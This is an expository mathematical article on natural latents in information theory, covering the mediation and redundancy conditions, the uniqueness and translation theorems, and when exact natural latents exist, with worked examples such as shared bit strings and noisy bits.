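# When Natural Latents Exist, and How Stochastic Natural Latents Relate to Deterministic Ones

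## What a natural latent is

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for all the statistical dependence between parts of a system and that an observer can recover from each part alone. The usual example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Given the temperature, the molecular details of one chunk of the gas don't help predict those of another chunk some distance away, and measuring either chunk reveals the temperature. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment theory, introduced the idea in 2023 on the forum LessWrong to work out when one agent's concepts translate into another's.

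Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, begin with two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. For example, both might predict a series of coin flips. Alice's model contains a hidden bias, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each flip lands heads with that probability. Bob's model instead contains an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. Each flip is a draw from the urn, with red for heads, and after each draw the ball goes back with a new ball of the same colour. After h heads and t tails, both give the next flip a probability of (h+1)/(h+t+2) of landing heads. They agree on the probability of every sequence, so no number of flips can distinguish their models. But Alice's bias never changes while Bob's urn changes at every flip, and it is not obvious how Bob could express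 "the bias is above one half" in terms of his own variables.

Wentworth and Lorell connect this difficulty with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that theories can make all the same predictions and still differ radically in their internal structure. They care about translation between different models, whether the models belong to people and AI systems, to people from different cultures, or to physicists who want to keep using a concept from Newtonian gravity in general relativity. Translation is also relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide range of minds learning about the same world come to use largely the same high-level concepts.

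The setting assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables and agree on how to divide those observables into parts, X and Y in the simplest case. X and Y might be two regions of space or two periods of time, though the mathematics requires neither. The agents may disagree about anything else.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The definitions use a few quantities from information theory, all measured in bits. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average amount of information needed to specify its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

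Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. Edward Witten's *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains it with a message and a receiver who hears it imperfectly. For example, if X is a fair bit and Y is a noisy copy that differs from it 10% of the time, a receiver who sees only Y still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X.

The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that seeing Y removes. For the noisy bit, it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Most of the conditions below use conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), which measures how much Y adds about X once Z is known. Conditioning on Z can create dependence as well as remove it. For example, two separate fair coin flips X and Y have no mutual information,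 but if Z records whether they match, anyone who knows Z can work out one flip from the other, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P. The formula is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)), and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. If a coin is fair but a forecaster believes it lands heads 90 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.737 bits per flip. The mutual information between X and Y is the KL divergence of their true joint distribution from one in which X and Y keep their individual distributions but are independent.

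### Two strings with shared bits

A comment on Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) gives an example simple enough to compute by hand. X and Y are strings of 2k bits each. They share their first k bits, and each has its own remaining k bits. All the bits are fair coin flips, independent except that the first k bits of X and Y match. With k = 3, X might be 101 001 and Y might be 101 110.

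Each string has an entropy of 2k bits. Y determines the first half of X and gives no information about the second half, so H(X|Y) = k and I(X;Y) = 2k − k = k. The KL formula gives the same answer. With k = 3, there are 512 possible pairs of strings, each with probability 1/512. If the two six-bit strings were independent, each pair would have probability 1/4096. The ratio is 8 for every pair that can occur, so the divergence is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which equals k.

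The obvious candidate for "what the two strings have in common" is the block of k shared bits. Call it S.

### Mediation and redundancy

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) defines a latent as any conditional distribution P(L|X,Y), which is a rule that gives the probability of each value of L for each pair of observed values. The agents agree on P(X,Y), so it stays fixed, but they differ in the rule they attach to it. For S, the rule is a plain function. For Alice's bias, it gives the probability of each possible bias given the flips. Under this definition, "there is a latent such that..." means that some conditional distribution with the stated property exists.

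Mediation requires that X and Y be independent once one knows L. Whatever dependence they have must run through the latent. As a formula,

I(X;Y|L) = 0.

Redundancy requires that each observable alone give as much information about L as both together. Someone who has seen X should learn nothing more about L from Y, and the reverse:

I(L;Y|X) = 0 and I(L;X|Y) = 0.

When these quantities are not zero, they are the errors of the latent. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) illustrates them with two cameras in opposite corners of one room. The mediation error is the agreement between the two feeds that the latent doesn't explain. The redundancy error is what a viewer who has watched the first feed would still learn about the latent from the second.

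Wentworth and Lorell write the same errors as KL divergences. If L mediates between X and Y, the joint distribution factors as P(L)P(X|L)P(Y|L), and the divergence of the true distribution from that product is I(X;Y|L). If X alone suffices for L, the joint distribution factors as P(X,Y)P(L|X), and the divergence from that product is I(L;Y|X). Divergences suit their proofs, which manipulate factorizations as diagrams, but mutual information is easier to calculate with.

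Each condition is easy to satisfy without the other. A latent that equals X mediates perfectly, because someone who knows X has nothing left to learn about X from Y, but it can contain far too much information to be redundant. A latent that always has the same value is perfectly redundant, but only because it contains no information. Natural latents are hard to find because they must satisfy both conditions at once.

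With more than two observables, redundancy has a strong and a weak form. Strong redundancy requires that each observable Xᵢ alone give as much information about L as all n observables together, that is, I(L; all the others | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i. Weak redundancy requires only that any n − 1 of them do so, that is, I(L; Xᵢ | all the others) = 0 for every i. When n = 2 the two forms are the same, because leaving out one observable leaves just the other.

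*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* illustrates strong redundancy with a thermometer, which gives the same reading anywhere in a bucket of water at equilibrium. It illustrates weak redundancy with a biased die, where 999 rolls give nearly the same information about the bias as 1000. Suppose a coin is flipped 1000 times, Alice has a uniform prior over its bias, and each flip counts as one observable. The bias then has a weak-redundancy error below a thousandth of a bit, but a strong-redundancy error of about four bits, because a single flip is poor evidence about the bias. The usual remedy is to regroup the observables. If X is the first 500 flips and Y is the other 500, either batch gives a decent estimate of the bias, and the strong-redundancy error falls to about half a bit. Regrouping also helps with proofs, because the error bounds for the weak form grow with the number of observables.

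*Natural Latents: The Math*, the post that introduced the definition, uses a die to show that the observed frequency of heads cannot replace the bias here. The exact frequencies over all 1000 rolls, together with 999 of the rolls, determine the remaining roll. The rolls are therefore not independent given the frequencies, so mediation fails. Redundancy also fails, because 999 rolls are not enough to determine the exact frequencies. Both conditions fail even though the frequencies differ from the bias only in their low-order digits. In the coin version, replacing the bias with the observed frequency raises the weak-redundancy error from under a thousandth of a bit to about 0.7 bits.

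### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy as just defined is a stochastic natural latent. The word marks what the definition allows: L may contain randomness that the observables do not settle. A deterministic natural latent satisfies mediation too, but its value must follow from each observable alone. The redundancy conditions become

H(L|X) = 0 and H(L|Y) = 0.

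The sources use "natural latent" differently. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell define "redundancy" as deterministic and call any variable that each observable determines by itself a "redund", so the natural latents in that paper are deterministic. The earlier posts mostly use the stochastic conditions.

The deterministic conditions imply the stochastic ones. Rearranging the definition of conditional mutual information gives

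H(L|X) = I(L;Y|X) + H(L|X,Y).

The entropy of a discrete variable is never negative, so I(L;Y|X) is at most H(L|X), and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. The mediation condition is the same in both definitions, so any deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with errors no larger. The definitions differ only in that each deterministic redundancy error includes an extra term, H(L|X,Y), which is the uncertainty about L that remains when both X and Y are known.

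The shared-bits example contains both deterministic and stochastic natural latents. S is deterministic because it can be read off either string, and given S, only the independent private bits remain. Now let L be S together with a coin flip independent of the strings. The strings are still independent given L, and once one string is known, the other adds no information about L, so all three stochastic errors are still zero. But the flip can't be recovered from the strings, so H(L|X) and H(L|Y) are 1 bit each, and L is not a function of the observables. The table compares S and L with some latents that fail.

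| Latent L | I(X;Y\|L) | I(L;Y\|X) | I(L;X\|Y) | H(L\|X) | H(L\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shared bits S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S and an unrelated coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A copy of X | 0 | 0 | k | 0 | k |
| A constant | k | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the last bits of X and Y match | k + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, L is a deterministic function of the two strings together, but it fails every condition. Neither string alone gives any information about L, and conditioning on L makes two previously independent private bits dependent.

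The unrelated noise can be anything. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of a latent that combines a coin's bias with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day in 2033. If one agent's latent includes the rainfall and another's includes a die roll, both contain the same information about the coin, but neither determines the other. This is why the uniqueness results are cleanest for deterministic latents.

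The rainfall is easy to remove, but in other latents the noise is hard to separate from the useful part. A coin's bias has endless binary digits, and a batch of flips reveals the first few but almost nothing about the rest. Rounding the bias brings it closer to being a function of each batch, but rounding too coarsely makes the two batches dependent again given the rounded value, which weakens mediation. It is not obvious that a good compromise always exists.

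### Approximate natural latents

Real systems rarely satisfy any of these conditions exactly, so the theory allows small errors. A latent is an approximate natural latent to within ε if none of its three errors exceeds ε. Some results instead bound the total error, the sum of the three, which is at most three times the largest.

For example, suppose we change the strings so that the last shared bit reaches Y through a channel that flips it one time in a hundred, and let L be the first k bits of X. L is a function of X, and it still mediates because the rest of X is private. Y no longer determines L exactly, since H(L|Y) = 0.081 bits, so L is an approximate deterministic natural latent with that error. If every shared bit passes through such a channel, the error grows to 0.081k, or about 8 bits when k is 100. Whether 8 bits is small depends on what we compare it with, which here is the 100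 bits in each block. Every latent, including the constant one, qualifies if ε is large enough, so saying that an approximate natural latent exists means little without specifying ε.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, the 2024 post that set out the deterministic version, uses "approximately determined" to mean that H(L|X) is close to zero. A footnote leaves open whether this implies that some function of X equals L with high probability. It does for discrete variables, because if the most likely value of a variable has probability p, its entropy is at least log₂(1/p) bits, which is never less than 1.44(1 − p). Averaging this bound over X shows that if H(L|X) is 0.05 bits, the best guess at L from X is wrong at most 3.5 percent of the time.

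The converse fails. Suppose L equals S 99 times in 100 and is otherwise a random string of a thousand bits. Guessing S is almost always right, but H(L|X) is about 10 bits because each of the rare exceptions takes about a thousand bits to specify. Low conditional entropy is the stricter requirement, and the theorems use it.

### The question of existence

Wentworth and Lorell state that a natural latent does not always exist, either exactly or to within a given error. The strings have one because the example was built to include it.

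In the noisy bit example, X is a fair bit and Y agrees with it nine times in ten, so the two have 0.531 bits of mutual information. If L is a copy of X, mediation holds, but the redundancy error H(L|Y) is 0.469 bits. A constant L satisfies redundancy but leaves a mediation error of 0.531 bits. Both errors are large relative to the mutual information. As *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) points out, mutual information measures how much two variables share without establishing that any random variable carries those bits. Determining whether a given pair X and Y has a natural latent therefore requires checking whether any of the infinitely many conditional distributions P(L|X,Y) brings the mediation error and both redundancy errors close to zero at once.

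## What the uniqueness theorems prove once a natural latent exists

Most of what Wentworth and Lorell prove about natural latents follows from one inequality, which relates two variables that may come from different agents' models. L is a mediator, meaning that X and Y are nearly independent given L. M is a redund, a discrete variable that X nearly determines and Y nearly determines too. Neither has to be a natural latent. Then

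H(M|L) ≤ I(X;Y|L) + H(M|X) + H(M|Y).

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about the redund M given the mediator L. It is at most the mediation error of L plus the two deterministic redundancy errors of M. If all three errors are zero, M is a function of L.

Wentworth and Lorell explain the result by treating L as the only channel through which information can move between X and Y. Both X and Y contain the information in M, so it must have gone through L. For example, if L is the temperature and pressure of a gas and M is whether the temperature exceeds 50°C, anyone who knows L can work out M. The result still holds if L also includes the outcome of an unrelated die roll, because the inequality doesn't limit how much information a mediator contains.

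### Proving the inequality

The uncertainty about M given L splits into a part that X removes and a part that remains:

H(M|L) = I(M;X|L) + H(M|X,L).

The last term is at most H(M|X), because knowing L as well as X can't increase the average uncertainty about M. To bound the other term, note that M and Y together give at least as much information about X as M does alone. By the chain rule for mutual information,

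I(M;X|L) ≤ I(M,Y;X|L) = I(X;Y|L) + I(M;X|Y,L).

The final term measures how much X adds about M once Y and L are known. That can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about M, which is at most H(M|Y). Adding the pieces gives the inequality.

Information theorists already knew this result in a slightly different form. *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality* (2025) lists it among standard inequalities, with H(M|X,L) and H(M|Y,L) on the right-hand side instead of H(M|X) and H(M|Y). When L is constant, that inequality becomes H(M) ≤ I(X;Y) + H(M|X) + H(M|Y). So if X and Y each determine M exactly, the entropy of M is at most I(X;Y).

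The proof in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses diagrams instead. Its main tool is the "Dangly Bit Lemma": if X determines M to within ε bits, then attaching a copy of M to X in any diagram raises the diagram's error by at most ε. The proof starts from the mediation diagram, attaches one copy of M to X and another to Y, and then drops X and Y. In the remaining diagram, L alone connects the two copies of M, and the error is H(M|L).

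The same bound holds for more than two observables. If L makes all n of them independent, it also makes any two of them independent, so we can apply the inequality to any pair. The bound doesn't grow with n, provided that each observable alone nearly determines M.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem numerically with a coin. Carol has a uniform prior over the coin's bias. She flips it 1000 times and records the median, which for a coin is whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1000 times. Let X and Y be the two batches, L the bias and M the median of the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so I(X;Y|L) = 0. The first batch determines its own median, so H(M|X) = 0. The second batch nearly always has the same median, and M is seriously in doubt given Y only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about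 6 percent. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that H(M|Y) is 0.058 bits.

The inequality then gives H(M|L) ≤ 0.058 bits. Their theorem counts the larger redundancy error twice, which gives a looser bound of 0.12 bits, and they leave the sharper bound as an exercise. The actual value is about 0.041 bits. M has an entropy of 1 bit, so knowing the bias removes nearly all the uncertainty about the median. Even at 0.058 bits, someone who guessed the median from the bias would be wrong at most 2.9 percent of the time.

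### Minimality, maximality and uniqueness

A deterministic natural latent N is both a mediator and a redund, so it can take either place in the inequality.

If N takes the place of M, then for any mediator L,

H(N|L) ≤ I(X;Y|L) + H(N|X) + H(N|Y).

Every mediator contains nearly all the information in N, so N is the smallest mediator. This property is called minimality. In the example of two strings X and Y whose first k bits match, the mediators include the shared block S, the whole of X, the whole of Y, and S together with any of X's private bits. Each of these contains S.

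If N takes the place of L, then for any redund M,

H(M|N) ≤ I(X;Y|N) + H(M|X) + H(M|Y).

Maximality means that N nearly determines every redund, so N is the largest redund. In the strings, the first shared bit and the parity of the shared block are both redunds, and both are functions of S.

The proof that N is minimal uses only its redundancy, and the proof that it is maximal uses only the fact that it is a mediator. A latent that satisfies both conditions is therefore an upper bound on redunds and a lower bound on mediators.

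Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition, that these properties could lead many kinds of systems to use natural latents. A system that predicts one observable from another through a narrow channel has a reason to represent the smallest mediator, and one that can't rely on any single input has a reason to track the largest redund. The theorems compare latents that agents already have, but don't establish which latents an agent will learn.

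Uniqueness follows from applying the inequality in both directions to two deterministic natural latents, N and N′. If their errors are all at most ε, then H(N|N′) and H(N′|N) are each at most 3ε. If the errors are zero, each latent is a function of the other, so they differ only in how they label the same values.

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* illustrates this with a field of tulips and sunflowers. Alice sorts the plants into "tulips" and "sunflowers", while Bob sorts them into "snarks" and "boojums" with slightly different cut-offs. The observables are height and colour, either of which is enough to identify the species, and the two are unrelated within a species. Up to a small error, a snark must therefore be a tulip and a boojum a sunflower. The guide adds that the distinction is natural only relative to the data, so both agents would need a new model if someone painted every tulip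 in the world blue.

Approximate uniqueness allows two latents to differ slightly. Suppose again that the last shared bit reaches Y through a channel that flips it one time in a hundred. Alice uses the first k bits of X as her latent, and Bob uses the first k bits of Y. Both latents mediate exactly, and each has a single nonzero redundancy error of 0.081 bits. The inequality limits Alice's uncertainty about Bob's latent to 0.081 bits, and her actual uncertainty equals that limit.

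Uniqueness also appears in Sam Eisenstat's more general theory of condensation, which divides a model into separate latents for different groups of observables. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) derives the uniqueness of exact natural latents from Eisenstat's agreement theorem. In two perfect condensations, any latent in one model is a function of the corresponding latent in the other, together with the latents that contribute to larger groups. A natural latent contributes to every observable, so there is no larger group, and the two natural latents must be functions of each other. But a perfect condensation exists only if each observable alone is enough to recover every latent that contributes to it.

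### The stochastic version

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell worked with stochastic redundancy. The conclusion is weaker, and the theorem has an extra assumption. For two observables, the result is

I(M;X,Y|L) ≤ I(X;Y|L) + I(M;Y|X) + I(M;X|Y) + 2·I(M;L|X,Y).

The left side is the information that M gives about the observables beyond what L gives. If it is zero, M is a noisy function of L. Someone who knows L can then, without looking at X or Y, make a random draw that has the same statistical relationship to X and Y as M does.

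The proof follows the same steps as before. I(M;X,Y|L) splits into I(M;X|L) and I(M;Y|X,L), and the chain rule bounds each part. However, knowing L can increase the mutual information between M and an observable by up to I(M;L|X,Y). The last term has a factor of 2 because this increase can occur once in each part.

Wentworth and Lorell remove that term by assuming that the two agents' latents, M and L, are independent given the observables X and Y.

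The conclusion can fail without this assumption. Take the two strings and a fair coin flip R that is independent of both. Let L be S together with R, and let M record whether R matches the last private bit of X. L mediates exactly. M is a fair coin flip independent of the strings, so it satisfies stochastic redundancy exactly. But someone who knows L can combine R with M to work out the last bit of X, so M gives them one bit of information about X that L doesn't contain. The conclusion fails here because R connects M to L without going through either string.

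The agents' predictions don't determine whether the assumption holds. Alice's and Bob's models each give the distribution of that agent's own latent given X and Y, but neither specifies how the two latents vary together once X and Y are known. Alice can make the assumption true by resampling, which means using fresh randomness to draw a new latent from the distribution of her old one given X and Y. The new latent has the same joint distribution with X and Y as the old one, so its errors are the same. If the old latent is a coin's bias, the new one is a random draw from Alice's posterior distribution after she has seen the flips. The theorem then applies to that draw, which need not equal the original bias.

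Resampling is unnecessary if X and Y nearly determine Alice's latent, because any direct interaction between her latent and Bob's can then be no larger than the small uncertainty that remains about hers. So the deterministic theorem doesn't need the assumption.

Strict uniqueness fails even with independent latents, because appending an unrelated coin flip to S leaves the stochastic errors at zero. If Alice and Bob each append a different flip, his latent leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about hers, and with a hundred flips each, it leaves 100 bits. So no multiple of the stochastic errors can bound H(N|N′). Two stochastic natural latents only have to agree on what they reveal about the observables.

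Wentworth and Lorell later called this an "ugly and confusing caveat" and rewrote the paper around deterministic latents in September 2025. They thought they had proved that the change lost no generality, but the proof had a fatal flaw. A machine-checked replacement did not appear until August 2026, in Lorell's *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026).

### When Alice can guarantee a translation

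The September paper applies these results to Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X and Y. Let A be Alice's latent and B be Bob's, and assume that both mediate. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure that A is a function of B, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if A is a deterministic natural latent.

Sufficiency follows directly from minimality. If Alice's latent A is natural, every mediator determines it, including Bob's latent B. Alice doesn't need to know anything about Bob's model except that B is a mediator.

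The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the whole string X and Alice's is S, he can work out hers, but she can't work out his private bits. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the results more symmetrically, presenting natural latents as conditions under which the latents of two models "must translate into one another's". Translation in both directions follows only if both latents are natural.

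To prove necessity, suppose that Alice has her guarantee. Bob can use X as his latent, because a copy of X always mediates, so the guarantee implies that A is a function of X. Bob could also use Y, so A must be a function of Y too. A is therefore a redund, and since it mediates by assumption, it is a deterministic natural latent.

With n observables, Bob's latent can be all of them but one. Given that latent, only one observable remains uncertain, so the observables are conditionally independent. Alice's guarantee then requires that these n − 1 observables determine A. The same argument applies whichever observable is omitted, so any n − 1 observables determine A, which is the weak form of redundancy. The March paper uses the same argument with noisy functions to derive the stochastic conditions.

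Both directions also hold approximately. Suppose Alice wants Bob to have at most ε bits of uncertainty about A, whichever exact mediator B he uses. Setting B to X and then to Y shows that H(A|X) and H(A|Y) must both be at most ε. Conversely, if both are at most ε, the central inequality limits Bob's uncertainty to 2ε. If his latent mediates only approximately, we add its mediation error to that limit.

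So where no deterministic natural latent exists, Alice can't have an exact guarantee with any mediating latent. She also can't have a guarantee to within ε bits if every mediating latent has a redundancy error above ε for at least one observable, because a Bob who uses that observable as his latent will have more than ε bits of uncertainty about hers. For example, if the observables are the fair bit X and its noisy copy Y, and Alice uses X as her latent while Bob uses Y, he has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about hers.

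Translation can still succeed without a guarantee. For example, if Bob also uses X, he and Alice agree perfectly. The necessity proof relies on unusual latents, such as one that explains the agreement between two cameras by storing the entire feed from one of them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore state the result "absent further constraints". If we knew that Bob preferred compact latents, or that he learned much as Alice does, she might be able to rely on translation without a natural latent, but that would require a theorem that used the extra assumption.

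### Which results assume existence

The minimality, maximality, uniqueness and sufficiency results all assume that X and Y have a natural latent, whereas the central inequality and the necessity theorem hold whether or not one exists.

| Result | Premises | Conclusion in the exact case | Existence premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central inequality | L mediates; X and Y each determine M | M is a function of L | No |
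| Minimality | N is a deterministic natural latent; L mediates | N is a function of L | **Yes** |
| Maximality | N is a deterministic natural latent; X and Y each determine M | M is a function of N | **Yes** |
| Uniqueness | N and N′ are deterministic natural latents | Each is a function of the other | **Yes** |
| Stochastic version | L mediates; M satisfies stochastic redundancy; L and M interact only through X and Y | M is a noisy function of L | No |
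| Stochastic equivalence | N and N′ are stochastic natural latents that interact only through X and Y | Both give the same information about X and Y | **Yes** |
| Sufficiency | The agents agree on P(X,Y); B mediates; A is a deterministic natural latent | A is a function of B | **Yes** |
| Necessity | The agents agree on P(X,Y); A mediates and is a function of every mediating latent Bob might use | A is a deterministic natural latent | No |

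The last two results also assume that the agents agree exactly on the probabilities of the observables. Even small differences in their predictions can undermine the guarantee.

Allowing larger errors makes it easier for a natural latent to exist, but it weakens the theorems' conclusions. The noisy bit has no exact natural latent, but if we allow errors of up to 0.54 bits, both a copy of X and a constant are approximate deterministic natural latents. The central inequality bounds the uncertainty about the copy, given the constant, by the sum of the constant's mediation error and the copy's redundancy error. That sum is 0.531 + 0.469 = 1 bit, which is the copy's entire entropy. At this tolerance, Alice and Bob can each have an approximate natural latent for the same observables even though Bob's latent gives no information about Alice's.

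## Exact natural latents: which distributions have one

For two observables X and Y that take finitely many values, we can say exactly which joint distributions have a natural latent with all three errors equal to zero. Whether one exists depends first on which values of X and Y can occur together.

### Blocks

We can list the possible values of X in one column and those of Y in another, leaving out any value with probability zero, and link x to y whenever P(x,y) > 0. Two values belong to the same block if a chain of links joins them. The values that X and Y take together are always linked, so they fall in the same block, and either one alone determines the block's label, which we call B.

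The following table of joint probabilities has two blocks. The first contains the values 1 and 2 of both variables and has probability 0.6. The second contains 3 and 4 and has probability 0.4.

| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 1** | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| **X = 2** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| **X = 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **X = 4** | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

X and Y have an exact natural latent if and only if they are independent within every block, in which case the block label is a deterministic natural latent. The distribution in the table meets this condition. In the first block, Y is 2 with probability 3/4 whether X is 1 or 2. In the second, Y is equally likely to be 3 or 4 whatever X is.

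A table can have blocks and still lack an exact natural latent. Suppose we change the second block so that the pairs (3,3) and (4,4) have probability 0.15 each, while (3,4) and (4,3) have 0.05 each. The links and the blocks stay the same, but within the second block X now predicts Y correctly three times in four, so the modified table has no exact natural latent.

If the test fails, four cells of the table are enough to show it. Csirmaz (2023) points out in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* that if X and Y are dependent within some block, we can choose two values of X and two of Y so that either exactly one of the four joint probabilities is zero, or all four are positive and the products along the two diagonals differ. The modified block is the second case, with products 0.0225 and 0.0025.

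### Proving the characterisation

For one direction, if X and Y are independent within every block, then I(X;Y|B) = 0. Each observable determines the block, so H(B|X) and H(B|Y) are also zero, and B meets all the deterministic conditions.

For the other direction, let L be any exact natural latent, possibly a stochastic one. Redundancy means that for every pair that can occur,

P(L|x,y) = P(L|x) = P(L|y).

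So if x and y are linked, they give L the same distribution. If y is also linked to x′, then x′ gives that distribution too, and so on along the chain. Every value in a block therefore gives L the same distribution. This makes L independent of X and Y given the block. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, calls this the double Markov property, after an exercise in a textbook by Imre Csiszár and János Körner.

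L can therefore contain information about the block, but none about where X and Y lie within it. Redundancy alone doesn't guarantee that L determines the block, since a constant latent is also redundant. Mediation does guarantee it, because when B replaces the redund M in the central inequality, all three terms on the right are zero, which gives H(B|L) = 0.

Take any block b and any value l of the latent that can occur in it. Given l, X and Y are in block b, and l carries no further information about them, so P(x,y|l) = P(x,y|b). By mediation, P(x,y|l) = P(x|l)P(y|l). P(x,y|b) is therefore also a product, so X and Y are independent within the block, which completes the proof.

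The last two steps also follow from an equation that holds for every latent with zero redundancy error, whether or not it mediates:

I(X;Y|L) = H(B|L) + I(X;Y|B).

To derive it, we use the chain rule to split I(X;Y|L) into the sum of I(B;Y|L) and I(X;Y|B,L), which is valid because X determines B. The first term equals H(B|L) because Y determines B. The second equals I(X;Y|B) because L adds nothing about X and Y once we know B.

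The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the block that remains once the latent is known. The second is the dependence within blocks, which no perfectly redundant latent can reduce. In the modified table, the second term is 0.075 bits, so any latent with zero redundancy error has a mediation error of at least that much. The block label achieves this minimum.

### Exact stochastic latents imply exact deterministic ones

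The proof allowed the initial latent to contain randomness and showed that B, which contains none, is a natural latent. So whenever an exact stochastic natural latent exists, an exact deterministic one does too.

It also shows that every exact stochastic natural latent L consists of the block label and noise. The noise can have a different distribution in each block, but it can't depend on anything else about X or Y. In the example with k shared bits, two strings are linked exactly when their first k bits match. With k = 3 there are eight blocks, one for each value of the shared bits S, and each block contains 64 equally likely pairs. S is the block label, and S together with an unrelated coin flip is a typical stochastic natural latent.

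Cryptographers proved a version of this result before anyone defined natural latents. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2012) studies two parties who hold correlated data and want to use it to generate a different correlated pair. Neither party should learn more about the other's output than its own output reveals. The paper uses the same three errors, which it calls the tension of X and Y given a third variable, to bound how fast the parties can do this. It proves that some variable makes all three errors zero if and only if some variable that X and Y each determine also mediates between them.

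The 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presents the exact case as the intuition behind the corresponding conjecture for small errors. The argument above doesn't directly extend to small errors, because it treats every link alike, however improbable the pair. The redundancy errors are averages over all the pairs, so two values joined by a rare link can give L very different distributions while adding almost nothing to the errors. The chain of equalities can then break at the links that keep a block connected.

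### A table with one block

The noisy bit, with flip probability q = 0.1, has the following joint distribution.

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **X = 1** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

All four pairs can occur, so there is only one block. Suppose L is perfectly redundant. X = 0 can occur with Y = 1, so L must have the same distribution given either value. The same is true of X = 1 and Y = 1. L therefore has the same distribution whether X is 0 or 1, and it contains no information about either bit.

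Every latent with zero redundancy error therefore leaves all 0.531 bits of mutual information unexplained. So no conditional distribution P(L|X,Y) gives an exact natural latent, including the copy of X and the constant ruled out earlier.

A table can have some zeros and still have only one block. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of X that comes out blank one time in ten. X = 0 never occurs with Y = 1, and X = 1 never occurs with Y = 0, but the blank occurs with both values of X, so it joins everything into one block. X and Y therefore have no exact natural latent, even though Y determines X nine times in ten and the two share 0.9 bits of mutual information.

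### How exceptional exact existence is

The argument for the noisy bit applies to any pair X and Y in which every combination of values has positive probability. Such a pair has only one block, so it has an exact natural latent only if X and Y are independent, in which case a constant works.

Wentworth and Lorell state the same restriction for any number of observables in *Natural Latents: The Math*. Even weak redundancy, which means that changing the value of one observable never changes the distribution of L, is enough to prove it. If every combination of values is possible, we can get from any combination to any other by changing one observable at a time, so L is independent of them all. Mediation then requires the observables to be independent of each other.

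This rules out an exact natural latent for the coin with a uniform prior over its bias, because every sequence of heads and tails has positive probability and any two batches of flips are correlated, however long. With a single flip in each batch, the pair is a noisy bit with q = 1/3.

For two bits, we can list all the exceptions. Boege uses computer algebra to examine every joint distribution of three bits in which one bit satisfies exact redundancy with respect to the other two. That bit can depend on the other two only if those two are always equal or always opposite. So two correlated bits have an exact natural latent only when each determines the other. Larger tables allow other cases, such as the two-block table above, but they still need zeros in the right places. If we chose the entries of a four-by-four table at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that any entry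 was zero would be nil, as would the probability that the variables were independent.

Continuous variables need a different argument, because we can't draw links between individual values that each have probability zero. For jointly Gaussian X and Y with correlation strictly between −1 and 1, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* uses Hans Witsenhausen's result that no function of X is perfectly correlated with a function of Y. Suppose L is perfectly redundant, and consider the expected value of some feature of L given both observables. By redundancy, this equals the expected value given X alone and also the expected value given Y alone, so it is both a function of X and a function of Y. If it varied, these two functions would be perfectly correlated, so it must be constant. This holds for every feature of L, so L contains no information about the observables.

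### Gács-Körner and Wyner common information

Information theorists arrived at the block label from a different question. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two people can extract from correlated data if both must get the same result without communicating. The documentation of dit, a software package for information theory, presents the question as a game. Each player sees the value of one variable, and all of them must write down the same symbol. They know the joint distribution in advance and try to maximize the symbol's entropy.

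With two players, the best strategy is to write down the block label. If x and y can occur together, the symbol for x must match the symbol for y. Such pairs link all the values in a block, so the symbol must be the same throughout the block. The players' score is therefore H(B), now known as the Gács-Körner common information. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) explains that the players can't do better by waiting for a long sequence of independent draws, even if they may disagree with a small probability that goes to zero. The best rate is still H(B) bits per draw, which is zero for noisy bits.

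H(B) can't exceed the mutual information, because X and Y both determine B and so

I(X;Y) = H(B) + I(X;Y|B).

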